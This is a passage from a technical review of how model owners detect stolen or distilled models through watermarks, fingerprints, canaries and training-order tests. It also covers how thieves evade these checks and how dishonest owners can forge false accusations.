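They also warn that repeated testing could reveal the domain to the host, who could then refuse all questions in it. Refusing would do serious harm to a medical service if the domain were medicine, but would barely affect a company whose customers never write in French if the domain were French. The two teams disagree about how well the domain stays hidden. Gloaguen and colleagues marked a model's answers on mathematics and found no trace of the watermark in 1,000 answers each on programming, medicine and general topics. Nasery and colleagues marked a model's answers on health and found a detectable signal in about 35% of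 the texts it wrote on other subjects. Nasery and colleagues had the weights, as a thief would, and prompted the model in an unusual way, which may explain the difference.

### Do output watermarks pass to a distilled model?

A thief can avoid all this by training a new model, called the student, on the old one's answers. Memorised fingerprints should then mostly disappear, as most trigger-set watermarks on classifiers do, because the thief never asks the secret questions. A watermark in the owner's ordinary outputs is different because it is in the text the thief trains on. Researchers call such a watermark "radioactive" if the student picks up a detectable trace of it.

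Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TextSeal* with three watermarks: their own, an older one it builds on, and SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbots. None of them changes the probability of any token on average. The key only determines the random choice among tokens the model might have written anyway. A 14-billion-weight model wrote out its reasoning and answers for 5,000 mathematics problems. As a careful distiller would, the researchers discarded solutions with wrong answers or repetitive text, along with problems that the student, a 3-billion-weight model, could already solve. The student then trained on the remaining solutions, roughly 2,000 to 2,400 for each watermark.

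All three watermarks passed to the student, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁰ for TextSeal. The student's accuracy on a standard set of school math problems rose from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%, about as much as it did without a watermark, so the thief would have noticed nothing wrong. Filtering for correct answers doesn't remove a watermark of this kind.

However, this test required more access than an ordinary black-box test. Sander and colleagues fed the student the same solutions it had trained on and recorded its most likely next token at every position, more than a million in all. To do the same, an owner would need to know which answers the thief had collected, perhaps from the logs of suspicious accounts, and have access to a service that reveals the next token after any given text. Obtaining those predictions one query at a time would be slow and conspicuous.

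*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that an owner with only query access, and no knowledge of which answers the thief used, could detect the inherited watermark if at least 10% of the training data carried it. With access to the weights, the p-value at 10% was below 10⁻¹⁰. The thief's training choices also changed the strength of the evidence. For the same number of scored tokens, the p-value was about 10⁻³² when training updated all the weights and 10⁻¹¹ when it updated only a small set of added weights. More passes over the data also strengthened the trace.

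### Shaping the outputs so that a student learns the mark

An ordinary red-green watermark favours all green tokens equally, including unlikely ones that hurt the text and teach the student little. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) choose the tokens for their effect on a future student. The owner can't know which model the thief will train, so a smaller model stands in for it. The method estimates how much training on each possible next token would increase the stand-in's overall preference for green tokens. After some simplification, the score of token t is

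$$\Delta_t=q_t\,\big(\mathbf 1[t\in S]-L\big),\qquad L=\sum_{s\in S}q_s .$$

Here q is the probability that the stand-in gives each token, S is the set of green tokens, and the bracket equals 1 − L for a green token and −L for any other. The owner's model adds a multiple of this score to each token's logit before selecting one. If L is 0.5, a green token with probability 0.4 scores 0.2, while one with probability 0.001 scores 0.0005. The watermark therefore acts mostly on tokens that were already plausible.

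With the owner's model equally accurate on school mathematics problems, this lowered the p-value for the student from 0.09 to 0.01. An accusation should require more than that, but the owner can gather more evidence by testing more pieces of text. For a student available only through queries, the owner gives it n different beginnings, records one next token after each, and calculates the share g that are green. The p-value is then at most

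$$\exp\!\big(-2n(g-\gamma)^2\big).$$

With γ at 25% and 10,000 beginnings, the bound is 0.14 for a green share of 26% and 0.0003 for 27%. The owner can set this threshold without collecting independent models, because the calculation relies only on the key being random and unrelated to an independent model's answers.

A thief's model can pick up a mark even if the thief never copies the owner's text. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes student models trained only on numerical scores for their answers, with the mark carried in the scores. The mark was still detectable after further training, although deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more.

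### What if the thief rewrites the training text?

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, simulated a thief who expects a watermark. A model with 9 billion weights wrote 200,000 question-and-answer pairs, and a Llama student with 7 billion weights trained on them. The owner judged the student only by the text it wrote in response to unrelated prompts, so this was a black-box test. In one version, the thief first ran the training text through an ordinary paraphrasing model. The last column shows how much this lowered the student's score on MT-Bench, a test of written answers.

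| Watermark | Preceding tokens used | Student tokens tested | p-value, original text | p-value, rewritten text | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | 0 | 3,000 | about 10⁻⁸¹ | about 10⁻⁵ | 21% |
| Red-green | 1 | 30,000 | about 10⁻⁷⁸ | about 10⁻⁷ | 15% |
| Red-green | 2 | 1 million | about 10⁻²³ | 0.86 | 20% |
| SynthID-Text | 0 | 3,000 | about 10⁻¹³ | 0.81 | 21% |
| SynthID-Text | 1 | 30,000 | about 10⁻²⁸ | 0.015 | 28% |
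| SynthID-Text | 2 | 1 million | 0.58 | above 0.99 | 32% |

Even without rewriting, the inherited mark fades quickly as the watermark depends on more preceding tokens. Each combination of preceding tokens has its own pattern, and longer combinations occur too rarely for the student to learn their patterns. With three preceding tokens, neither watermark was detectable in a million tokens of the student's text. Sander and colleagues detected SynthID-Text in their student even though it used a similar number of preceding tokens, so a student can apparently inherit a mark that isn't detectable in its ordinary answers.

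Rewriting weakened every detectable mark and removed some. It also cut the student's MT-Bench gain from distillation by between 44% and 84%. But Pan and colleagues used a paraphraser from 2023. A thief today could use a far better open model and would probably lose less of that gain.

They also describe a way to counteract the watermark after training, which changed the student's scores by less than 5% in most cases and sometimes improved them. They conclude that this removes the mark completely, but the simplest watermark still seems detectable in their own results. After removal, its p-value was 0.08 with 1,000 tokens, 0.03 with 2,000 and 0.01 with 3,000, while a student trained on unmarked text stayed near 0.6. If that trend continued, 30,000 tokens would give a Z-score of about 7.6, so an owner who tested a large enough sample would probably find the mark.

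Larger samples also magnify any flaw in the test. For SynthID-Text with no preceding tokens, the p-value for the student trained on unmarked text rose from 0.97 with 1,000 tokens to 0.999 with 3,000, moving further from chance in the direction that suggests innocence. With a different key, it might have fallen instead and falsely implicated the student. Common words probably cause this, since a watermark with no preceding tokens scores them the same way each time they appear. Counting each repeated combination only once, as Gloaguen and colleagues and Sander and colleagues do, largely prevents it.

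A thief who distils several owners' models may unintentionally weaken their watermarks. When Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text from two models, one with a red-green watermark and the other with SynthID-Text, the p-value rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 10⁻⁸ for the red-green mark and from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003 for SynthID-Text. Adding more sources, each with its own key, made detection even harder, while the student performed about as well as before.

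### What have the laboratories said?

Sander and colleagues at Meta present TextSeal partly as a safeguard against unauthorised distillation. Anthropic, by contrast, says it uses a version of SynthID-Text in new Claude models to comply with the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated text (*How Claude's text watermark works*, August 2026). The announcement doesn't mention distillation. Anthropic introduced this watermark after accusing the Chinese companies of distilling Claude, so the watermark can't have supported those accusations.

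It might support later ones, but that is uncertain. Anthropic says the key works together with "a few words that come before", and in Pan and colleagues' experiments, using even two preceding tokens was enough to hide SynthID-Text from a test of the student model's output. The watermark is also sparser in code, which often has only one correct continuation, so a thief copying Claude's programming ability would collect less of it. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes the watermark.

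Outsiders can't settle the question yet. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reported in November that much of Claude's text now carries the watermark, but that most people can't test for it because laboratories tightly control their detectors and keys.

Even a clear trace of Claude's watermark in another company's model would not show how it got there. The mark identifies the model that wrote a text, and Anthropic says it contains nothing about the user or account. People publish a lot of AI-written text, so a developer who trains on public web pages will collect some of it without ever querying Claude. Watermarked text would usually be a small share of the training data, perhaps too small to detect, but that share will grow as more providers mark their models' output.

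## Can a dishonest owner bring about a false positive?

The tests described so far assume that the owner follows the scheme when preparing the evidence. A dishonest owner can instead build a trigger set that independent models will also match. Liu and colleagues call the resulting accusation a false claim, and they made false claims succeed against all six schemes they tested. These false positives are deliberate, unlike the accidental ones in dataset inference, and one trigger set can work against many models built for the same task.

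### What the judge checks

In Liu and colleagues' general scheme, the trigger set consists of n inputs xᵢ with expected answers yᵢ, which are wrong because independent models would often agree on right ones. The judge calculates each model's match rate,

$$M(F)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[F(x_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ y_i\ \text{is wrong}\big],$$

and accepts the claim if the owner's model and the suspect both exceed a threshold T. The timestamp on the owner's commitment must also be earlier than any that the suspect's developer has. Dataset inference fits the same outline, except that the judge scores the whole set of pictures at once.

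Without a timestamp, a dishonest owner could query a competitor's model, find inputs that it gets wrong, train another model to make the same mistakes and claim to have had that model all along. The timestamp prevents this by requiring the owner to choose the trigger set before the competitor's model exists. But the owner can still cause a false positive with a trigger set that works on models they have never seen, as adversarial examples often do. The timestamp can't rule this out because it doesn't show how the trigger set was made.

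Liu and colleagues also knew of no existing model with a timestamp, so a claim against a model already on the market would not even need examples that transfer.

### A trigger set made to transfer

Liu and colleagues' dishonest owner trains a model in the normal way, along with several helper models for the same task. The owner then takes an ordinary picture x with correct label y and looks for an altered version x̂ that misleads all of these models at once:

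$$\max_{\lVert \hat x-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \ell\big(F_{\text{owner}}(\hat x),y\big)+\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{F\in H}\ell\big(F(\hat x),y\big).$$

H is the set of helper models, ℓ is the loss, and ε is the most each colour value can change, here 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The owner records the resulting wrong answer, whatever it is, as the expected one. If the scheme requires a particular wrong answer, the owner minimises the loss for that answer instead. Such targeted examples rarely transfer to other models when optimised against only one, but optimising against several helps.

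A dishonest owner needs to depart only slightly from each scheme's instructions. For Adi and colleagues' watermark, the owner submits altered pictures instead of abstract ones. For conferrable examples, the owner skips the step that rejects pictures which also fool independent models. DAWN is a watermark that returns wrong answers to a small share of customers' queries, so that a copy trained on those answers will learn them. A secret key determines each wrong answer. The owner makes altered pictures that produce these answers, then pretends that a customer sent them. For dataset inference, the owner alters the private pictures so that they lie further from the decision boundary. Models that never trained on those pictures then have larger margins on them too.

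The attack takes little computing time. On CIFAR-10, the owner needed ten helper models, as two were not enough. Each helper took 18 minutes to train on one graphics processor, and making 100 trigger pictures took about 14 minutes. An owner whose model had 75% accuracy could still claim one with 86.3% under the mixed threshold described below. The owner does need data similar to the suspect's, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may protect models trained on rare or private data.

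### Three ways to set the threshold

The judge must choose one T for all claims before receiving any of them. To do this, the judge runs the scheme honestly on their own model and measures how other models score. Liu and colleagues consider three rules for choosing T.

An "independent" threshold equals the highest match rate among several independent models. It is low, so it catches many thieves, but an innocent model that scores slightly higher will be judged stolen. An "extracted" threshold equals the lowest match rate among several copies of the judge's model. It is usually high, which makes false claims hard, but a thief can escape detection by altering the model only a little more than the judge altered those copies. A "mixed" threshold averages the two groups, and Liu and colleagues consider it the most sensible in practice.

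The table shows the thresholds on CIFAR-10 and the results of false claims against a model with a different architecture and different training images. The "blind watermark" of Li, Hu and colleagues (2019) uses a separate network to make trigger images look like ordinary ones. The figures for dataset inference are effect sizes on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Scheme | Independent threshold | Mixed threshold | Extracted threshold | Suspect's score under a false claim |
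|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract pictures | 10.0 | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 |
| Entangled watermark | 1.8 | 32.9 | 64.0 | 69.3 |
| Blind watermark | 23.0 | 61.5 | 100 | 94.3 |
| DAWN | 1.0 | 38.5 | 76.0 | 69.3 |
| Conferrable examples | 28.0 | 57.5 | 87.0 | 94.3 |
| Dataset inference | 90.0 | 81.4 | 72.8 | 100 |

Every false claim had a match rate that exceeded the mixed threshold. When the suspect shared either the owner's architecture or training data, match rates rose to between 78% and 100%. On ten ImageNet classes, they ranged from 73% to 97%, again above every mixed threshold.

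Liu and colleagues report that only the blind watermark withstood the extracted threshold, but by their own figures DAWN also withstood it in the setting shown here, since 69.3% is below 76%. The blind watermark withstood it because its threshold was 100%, which would let a thief escape by changing a single answer. Dataset inference's thresholds are in the wrong order because an independent model scored higher than some copies even when the owner was honest.

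The extracted thresholds are also too high to catch some stolen copies. Liu and colleagues made their copies by lightly fine-tuning the owner's model, so the copies stayed very close to it. Shafieinejad and colleagues instead trained copies on a watermarked model's answers. To catch those, a judge would need a threshold below 20% for abstract pictures, far below the 94% that a false claim can reach.

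### False claims against Amazon

Liu and colleagues also accused the model behind Amazon's Rekognition service, which detects facial features in photographs, without knowing its architecture or training data. They used two helper models and their own model, trained on a public collection of celebrity faces called CelebA, to make trigger pictures that Amazon's model matched 68% of the time.

This was enough to exceed every extracted threshold, including the blind watermark's, but some of these results are weak evidence. The task had only two possible answers, and some schemes barely worked on it. The blind watermark's independent and extracted thresholds were 55% and 56%, so it could hardly distinguish a stolen model from an innocent one. The entangled watermark's independent threshold was 3.7%, higher than its extracted threshold of 2%, when it should have been lower. The results are more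 convincing for abstract pictures, DAWN and conferrable examples, whose extracted thresholds were 59%, 45% and 36%.

An honest dataset inference test of Amazon's model gave an effect size of 0, which suggests that Amazon had not trained on CelebA. With the altered pictures, dataset inference gave an effect size of 99.9.

False claims may be easier when many developers build on the same public model. *SWAP* (2025) examined classifiers that different developers had made from CLIP, a public model that links pictures and text, by training only a small "soft prompt". Pictures altered to fool CLIP itself, using an ordinary attack and changes of at most 8/255, also misled these independent classifiers at a high rate, mostly into the same wrong answer. In this setting, a dishonest owner could make such pictures with the public model instead of training helper models.

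Access to the suspect's weights doesn't rule out false claims either. *SELF* (2025) attacked HuRef, a fingerprint computed from a language model's weights and some input text. By choosing the text, the attackers made two unrelated models, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama2-7B, look closely related.

### The same training protects the innocent and hides the thief

An honest developer can defend against transferred adversarial examples with adversarial training. Liu and colleagues tried this on the CIFAR-10 suspect model, training it against alterations as large as those in the trigger set. Its match rate fell from 94.3% to 32.5%, and its accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.1%. They estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, which is a lot of extra time for an innocent developer who may never be accused.

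Even then, the protection was incomplete. A match rate of 32.5% is below the mixed thresholds for the blind watermark and conferrable examples, but above the 29% threshold for abstract pictures. With 100 trigger pictures, the rate varies by about five percentage points by chance, so roughly three in four accusations judged against the 29% threshold would still succeed if the matches were statistically independent. The experiment covered only examples that could cause any wrong answer, so it doesn't show how the developer would fare against DAWN or the entangled watermark. A dishonest owner could also use larger alterations than the developer trained against, though a judge might notice them.

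A thief can also use the same training to escape detection. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum's adversarially trained thief matched only 15% of the conferrable examples. To catch that thief, a judge would need a threshold below 15%, but that threshold would also condemn the protected but falsely accused developer, whose model matched 32.5%. Some independent models would fail even an honest test, since the highest of them scored 28% on conferrable examples in Liu and colleagues' experiment. These figures come from separate experiments, but no threshold classifies all of these models correctly.

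More trigger pictures would not solve this, because the thief's match rate would still be lower than the innocent developer's. The judge can't treat adversarial training as suspicious either, because false claims give honest developers another reason to use it. Szyller and Asokan found that adversarial training also limits how well an owner can watermark the same model. They argue that researchers should test for such conflicts when they design a protection.

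### Can the judge check the trigger set?

False claims work because the owner can depart from the prescribed procedure undetected. As a check, a judge could test the owner's trigger set on several models known to be independent. Liu and colleagues suggest rejecting the claim if the test flags all of them as stolen.

That rule is too lenient. Suppose a trigger set would make 60% of independent models fail, and the judge has ten reference models. If they fail independently, the probability that all ten fail is 0.6%, so the claim would almost always go ahead. A judge who rejected any trigger set that made even one reference model fail would almost certainly reject this one. The reference models must also stay secret. An owner who could query them through repeated disputes might make a trigger set on which other models fail but the reference models don't, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting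 the number of disputes or charging for them. For a large language model, training even one reference model from scratch could cost more than the dispute is worth.

Another idea is for the owner to prove cryptographically that the trigger set came from the prescribed procedure. This can't work for watermarks like Adi and colleagues', where the owner chooses the initial pictures, because an owner who chose adversarial examples could still prove that every later step was done correctly. For fingerprints, the proof would also have to cover the training of the owner's model, because a manipulated model could yield a transferable trigger set even if the owner then followed the procedure exactly.

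Such proofs are still slow to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes for language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving 1,000 steps would therefore take between one and a half and three days, which some owners might accept. But these figures are for fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. For full training, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite about 15 minutes per iteration for a VGG-11, a fairly small image classifier, so proving 10,000 iterations would take more than three months. They consider full proofs impractical for language models.

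Their own system needs much less computation because it proves only how well a finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test data, and the developer proves the resulting score. Proving the main operations takes about two minutes for a 13-billion-weight model. The proof doesn't show how the developer trained the model, so it wouldn't expose a model built to support false claims.

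### Can the judge make the trigger set?

If the judge makes the trigger set, the owner cannot fill it with adversarial examples. For a watermark, the judge must do this before the owner releases the model, because the owner has to train the model on the judge's pictures. The judge would then have to make a trigger set for every protected model, even though few would ever be disputed. Fingerprints are more convenient, since the owner can commit to the model alone and the judge can generate the fingerprint if there is a dispute. Manipulated models are still a concern, so the judge would also need to test the fingerprint on independent models.

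Liu and colleagues say this remedy doesn't suit dataset inference, because the owner could alter the training data beforehand. They say it doesn't suit DAWN either, because DAWN's triggers come from customers. They suggest that DAWN's customers sign their queries, but an owner could still pay a customer to send adversarial queries.

*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. A registration authority chooses a secret key and a collection of texts. The key determines an encoder, a small network that turns each text into a scrambled input, and the owner trains the model to recover the text. In a dispute, the judge chooses one of the texts, sends its encoded version to the suspect and measures how closely the reply matches the original. The judge uses a different text in each dispute so one thief can't warn others which input to expect.

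Xiong and colleagues point out that two owners will almost never receive the same key, since there are about 10³⁸ possibilities. This prevents one kind of false claim, but it doesn't give the false positive rate, which is the probability that an unrelated model's reply is similar enough to the text to exceed the threshold. The scheme also depends on an authority that both sides trust.

### Letting a hash choose the answers

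Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, try to do without such an authority. The model's owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 possible answers. A cryptographic hash, a function that turns any text into an unpredictable number, then selects the expected answer to each question, and the owner trains the model to give those answers. The input to the hash includes all the questions and the whole list, so changing any part of either changes the selection for all ten questions.

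The test flags a suspect model as stolen if its replies to at least two of the ten questions begin with the expected answers. Russinovich and colleagues assume that an unrelated model matches each answer with probability 1 in 1,000, which makes the false positive rate about 4.5 in 100,000.

But a dishonest owner can keep rewriting the questions until the hash selects some answers that independent models already give. Suppose that nearly every model begins its reply to each question with a predictable phrase, such as "Sure", and that the phrase is on the list. The hash selects that phrase for a given question with probability 1/256, and for at least two of the ten questions with probability of about 0.0007. The owner would therefore need about 1,500 attempts on average, which a computer can make in well under a second. The owner could then train a model on all ten answers, as the scheme requires,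 and independent models would match two of them without being trained on them. Russinovich and colleagues' argument that forgery is infeasible concerns matching all ten answers, but their test requires only two.

A judge could prevent this by adding a random number to the hash after the owner has fixed the questions and the list. Trying the questions on unrelated models would also expose the trick. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar defence, which uses a hash of the question and a secret key to select the answer from words to which the model assigns somewhat low probability. If the owner chooses the key, the judge should take the same precautions. Neither defence against false claims helps catch a thief, and Nasery and colleagues showed that a hostile host can evade Chain & Hash.

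### Targeted fingerprints

Some fingerprints for image classifiers compare how two models respond to the same pictures, for example how much each model's output changes when a picture changes, rather than looking for wrong answers. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *FIT-Print* that a dishonest owner can make a different kind of false claim with these fingerprints by altering pictures to make them unusually easy. Every competent model then gives the right answer with high confidence, so all the models look alike. Adversarial training probably offers little protection, since it teaches a model to give right answers.

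Shao and colleagues tried to cause false positives in three schemes, using classifiers of dog breeds and flowers. They succeeded most clearly against ModelDiff. On dogs, the average distance between independent models and the owner's fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 average for real copies, and the result on flowers was similar. For Zest, the average distance on dogs fell from 0.177 to 0.114, still above the 0.095 for copies. The third scheme, SAC, hardly separated copies from independent models even without an attack.

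Shao and colleagues criticize these schemes for accepting any resemblance between two models. Their own method, FIT-Print, requires the suspect model to reproduce a pattern that the owner registered in advance, such as a logo of 256 black and white squares. The owner adjusts a set of pictures until the protected model's responses to them encode the logo, one bit per square.

They describe two versions. FIT-ModelDiff gets each bit from a picture x and an altered version x + r:

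$$b=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\cos\big(F(x+r),F(x)\big)-\cos(\pi/8)\Big).$$

Here F gives the probability of every class, and the first cosine measures how similar the two outputs are. The bit is +1 if that cosine is above cos(π/8), about 0.92, and −1 otherwise. FIT-LIME divides a picture into 256 rectangles, blanks out different combinations of them and estimates how each rectangle affects the model's uncertainty. The sign of each effect gives one bit.

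The judge calculates the share of wrong bits. If an independent model's bits were fair coin flips, the probability of 80 or fewer errors out of 256 would be about one in a billion, so Shao and colleagues classify a suspect as stolen if its error rate is below 0.316. Both versions recognised all 48 stolen copies, which included fine-tuned, pruned and extracted models as well as models adapted to a new task. Neither gave a false positive in 144 checks of independent models, while IPGuard wrongly flagged 30.6% and SAC 39.6%. However, those 144 checks used only four original models and their descendants, each tested against the others' fingerprints, so they are weaker evidence about the false positive rate than checks of 144 separately trained models would be.

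The coin-flip calculation can also fail. When Shao and colleagues repeated the test using only each model's most likely class, independent models got 36.9% of the bits wrong on average with FIT-ModelDiff. With 256 fair coin flips, an error rate that low would occur only about once in 70,000 tries, although none of the independent models fell below the threshold. The calculation also applies to random pictures, and a dishonest owner would not choose pictures at random.

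Shao and colleagues tested a dishonest owner who added independent models to the optimisation. The false fingerprints still failed on other independent models, whose error rates barely changed. That is encouraging, but they acknowledge that they can't prove resistance to false claims, and the formula for FIT-ModelDiff suggests an easier attack. An unaltered picture gives +1 on every model, because the model's two outputs are identical. An owner who registered a logo made entirely of +1 bits could therefore claim any model. If the judge required a balanced logo with 128 bits of each kind, the owner would also need altered pictures that produce −1, which means changing a model's output substantially in any direction. Only 48 of those 128 pictures, or 38%, would have to work to keep the errors down to 80. Liu and colleagues' transferable examples misled an independent CIFAR-10 model at least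 94% of the time.

The judge could limit the size of the alterations, but the ones Liu and colleagues made were already small. Shao and colleagues did not test this attack, so a judge who uses FIT-ModelDiff would need to try each fingerprint on independent models, as with the older schemes. The attack doesn't apply directly to FIT-LIME.

FIT-Print withstood two attempts to remove the fingerprint by fine-tuning, with error rates of at most 0.149. The tests did not include adversarial training by the thief. This could be a serious problem for FIT-ModelDiff, because its −1 bits depend on small alterations to the input having a large effect on the output, and adversarial training prevents that effect. If half the bits are −1 and most of them change to +1, the error rate would approach 0.5 and the stolen model would pass as independent.

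## Can the false positive rate be guaranteed whatever the suspect does?

Most of the tests described so far depend on an estimate of how independent models score. That estimate was accidentally wrong for dataset inference on CIFAR-10, and a dishonest owner can deliberately make it wrong by choosing the trigger set. An owner can avoid the estimate by making a random choice before or during training and later testing whether the suspect's answers depend on that choice. An independent model can match the choice only by chance, and the owner, who knows how the choice was drawn, can calculate the probability of a match without knowing anything about the suspect. The secret keys of red-green watermarks already work this way, but the principle also applies to models without watermarks.

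### Why membership tests can't supply the rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, consider someone who wants to prove that a developer trained a model on a particular text x. The false positive rate is the probability that a model trained without x would fail the test anyway:

$$\text{FPR}=\Pr_{f\sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\big[\,T(f,x)\in S\,\big].$$

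D₀ is the developer's training data without x, f is a model trained on it, T is the test's score, and S is the range of scores that lead to an accusation. In a laboratory, researchers can train many such models and count how many score in S. For a commercial model, outsiders don't know D₀, and retraining would be far too expensive even if they did.

Many researchers instead compare x with text written after the developer collected the training data, which the model can't have seen. But newer text also differs in subject and style. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, examined a membership test that looks at the least probable words in a text. It separated older Wikipedia articles from newer ones with an AUC of about 0.7. The AUC was still 0.7 when they replaced the older articles with others the developer had held out of training, so the test was detecting the articles'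 age. When both groups came from the same period, the AUC was close to 0.5.

Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff date removes most of this difference. However, it tests only a small part of the data, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the developer may have collected that source months before the cutoff. In that case, none of the tested texts were in the training data.

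An author could also compare a published text with unpublished drafts, but final versions tend to be more polished, and publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. Even then, a model trained only on Wikipedia, with no excerpts from the books, would give "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne" because so many pages mention him.

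### Dataset inference for language models

Maini, Jia and colleagues hoped that many weak membership signals would add up to a reliable one. In their method, the owner supplies a suspect set, which the developer may have trained on, and a validation set of the same kind of text that the developer can't have had. The judge splits each set in half, computes 52 membership scores for every text in the first halves and trains a linear model on those scores to tell the two sets apart. The judge then applies the model to the second halves and uses a t-test to compare the two sets' average results.

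They tried this on Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text with 20 parts. With 1,000 texts from each set, the p-value was below 0.1 for every part. When they compared two halves of the held-out text, all the p-values were above 0.5. A cut-off of 0.1 is lenient, but the procedure adds some protection against false positives by repeating the test on ten random divisions and combining the p-values with a formula whose result is never lower than the largest of the ten.

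The method requires a validation set that matches the suspect set and has stayed strictly private. It also requires the suspect's loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the suspect assigns to a text), which a company may not reveal without a court order.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested what happens when these conditions are harder to meet. They ran this method and two others on 25 models, and only 201 of the 335 verdicts were right. On Pythia, with well-matched validation sets of 2,000 documents, dataset inference was right in 28 of 32 cases and made no false accusations. But it could wrongly flag a model when they compared a benchmark's official training and test sets. Szyller and colleagues used the same kind of comparison on CIFAR-10.

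*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) replaces the private validation set with text from a generator. When Zarzecki and colleagues tried this method in the same 32 cases, it was right in only 12, probably because 2,000 documents were too few to train a good generator. Even with a good comparison set, a high score may not mean the developer used the exact texts in question. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) finds that standard tests confuse a particular record with other versions of the same content.

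As with pictures, an owner of private data can make the two sets match by splitting the data at random before training. But a thief who obtains the held-out part can train on it too and erase the difference.

### Ranking a random canary

Zhang and colleagues recommend planting a canary, a meaningless string chosen at random from a known set of candidates. For example, a news publisher could attach a random nine-digit number to each article. To test a model, the publisher computes the model's loss on the real number and on all the alternatives, then checks where the real one ranks. If the publisher makes an accusation only when it is among the k lowest losses, then

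$$\text{FPR}\le \frac{k}{|\mathcal X|},$$

where |𝒳| is the number of candidates, here one billion. The proof is short. Whatever the model is like, at most k candidates can hold the first k places, and each candidate had the same chance of being the real one. A model may well favour some numbers, such as 123-456-789, but this leads to a false accusation only if the publisher happened to draw one of them, and the bound already allows for that.

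The bound therefore holds for any architecture, training data or training method, including adversarial training. It requires that the publisher drew the number at random and that the draw affected nothing else in the training data. A meaningless string hidden in a web page's code should meet the second condition, since hardly anyone would quote it. A developer who strips out hidden code would also remove the canary, which would reduce the test's power, but the bound on false positives would still hold.

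The same reasoning could apply to a planted fingerprint if the owner drew each answer at random and the judge ranked it against the alternatives. Chain & Hash instead relies on an assumed rate of chance matches.

### The order of the training data

An owner who planted no canaries may still have made a suitable random choice, because developers normally shuffle their training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the shuffled order as the canary. A palimpsest is a parchment on which older writing is still faintly visible beneath the new.

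The method works because language models remember recent training text slightly better than older text. In *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, Potts (2026) describes how a model's loss on a text drops sharply soon after the model trains on it, then gradually rises. In one example, a model after 80,000 training steps had its lowest average loss on text from step 75,000, followed by steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000. A model trained on a different sequence of the same kind of text did not show this pattern.

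To test a suspect, the owner takes a random sample of n training texts and notes the position tᵢ at which each appeared in training. The owner then obtains the probability that the suspect, μ, gives to each text xᵢ. Some texts are much more predictable than others, so the owner divides by the probability from a reference model μ₀ that is known to be independent. The score is the Spearman rank correlation, which measures whether texts that rank high on one quantity also tend to rank high on the other:

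$$\rho=\operatorname{Spearman}\Big(\log\frac{\mu(x_i)}{\mu_0(x_i)},\;t_i\Big).$$

It should be positive if the suspect derives from the owner's model, and close to zero otherwise. To get a p-value, the owner shuffles the positions m times, recomputes the correlation each time and calculates

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{j:\rho_j\ge\rho\}}{m+1},$$

where # counts the shuffles that score at least as high as the real order. If the suspect is independent, the real order is just one more shuffle, so it is equally likely to take any place among the m + 1 scores. An owner who accuses only when p is at most 1% is therefore wrong about an independent suspect at most 1% of the time. This doesn't require the suspect's data to differ from the owner's. The two developers may have trained on exactly the same texts, as long as they shuffled them separately.

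Leaving out the added 1s makes p-values too small, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. Without them, 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes with no real effect would give about 30 genes a p-value of exactly zero. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the corrected formula is exact. The formula printed in Kuditipudi and colleagues' algorithm can also give zero, although their theorem describes the corrected version.

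### How a tiny correlation becomes strong evidence

The correlations are usually between 0.001 and 0.1, far too small to see in a graph of individual texts. With a large sample, however, even a correlation of 0.01 is very unlikely to arise by chance. For an independent suspect, the quantity

$$t=\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

approximately follows a t-distribution, which for large n is practically a standard bell curve. With ρ = 0.01 and a million texts, t is about 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and the p-value is about 10⁻²³. With 100,000 texts, t is 3.2 and the p-value is 0.0008. With 10,000, t is only 1 and the p-value is 0.16.

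Kuditipudi and colleagues calculate their p-values this way because m shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/(m + 1), and running 10²³ shuffles is infeasible. The approximation is good for samples of this size but less certain for extremely small p-values. A judge who wanted the exact guarantee could run 9,999 shuffles and accuse only if the true order beat them all, for a false positive rate of one in 10,000.

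### Tests on 41 models

Kuditipudi and colleagues needed models whose training order was public, so they used Pythia and OLMo, another family of open language models. The Pythia developers trained one series on the original Pile and another on a deduplicated version. The table shows p-values for some of these models, for chat models that others made from them, and for two unrelated models.

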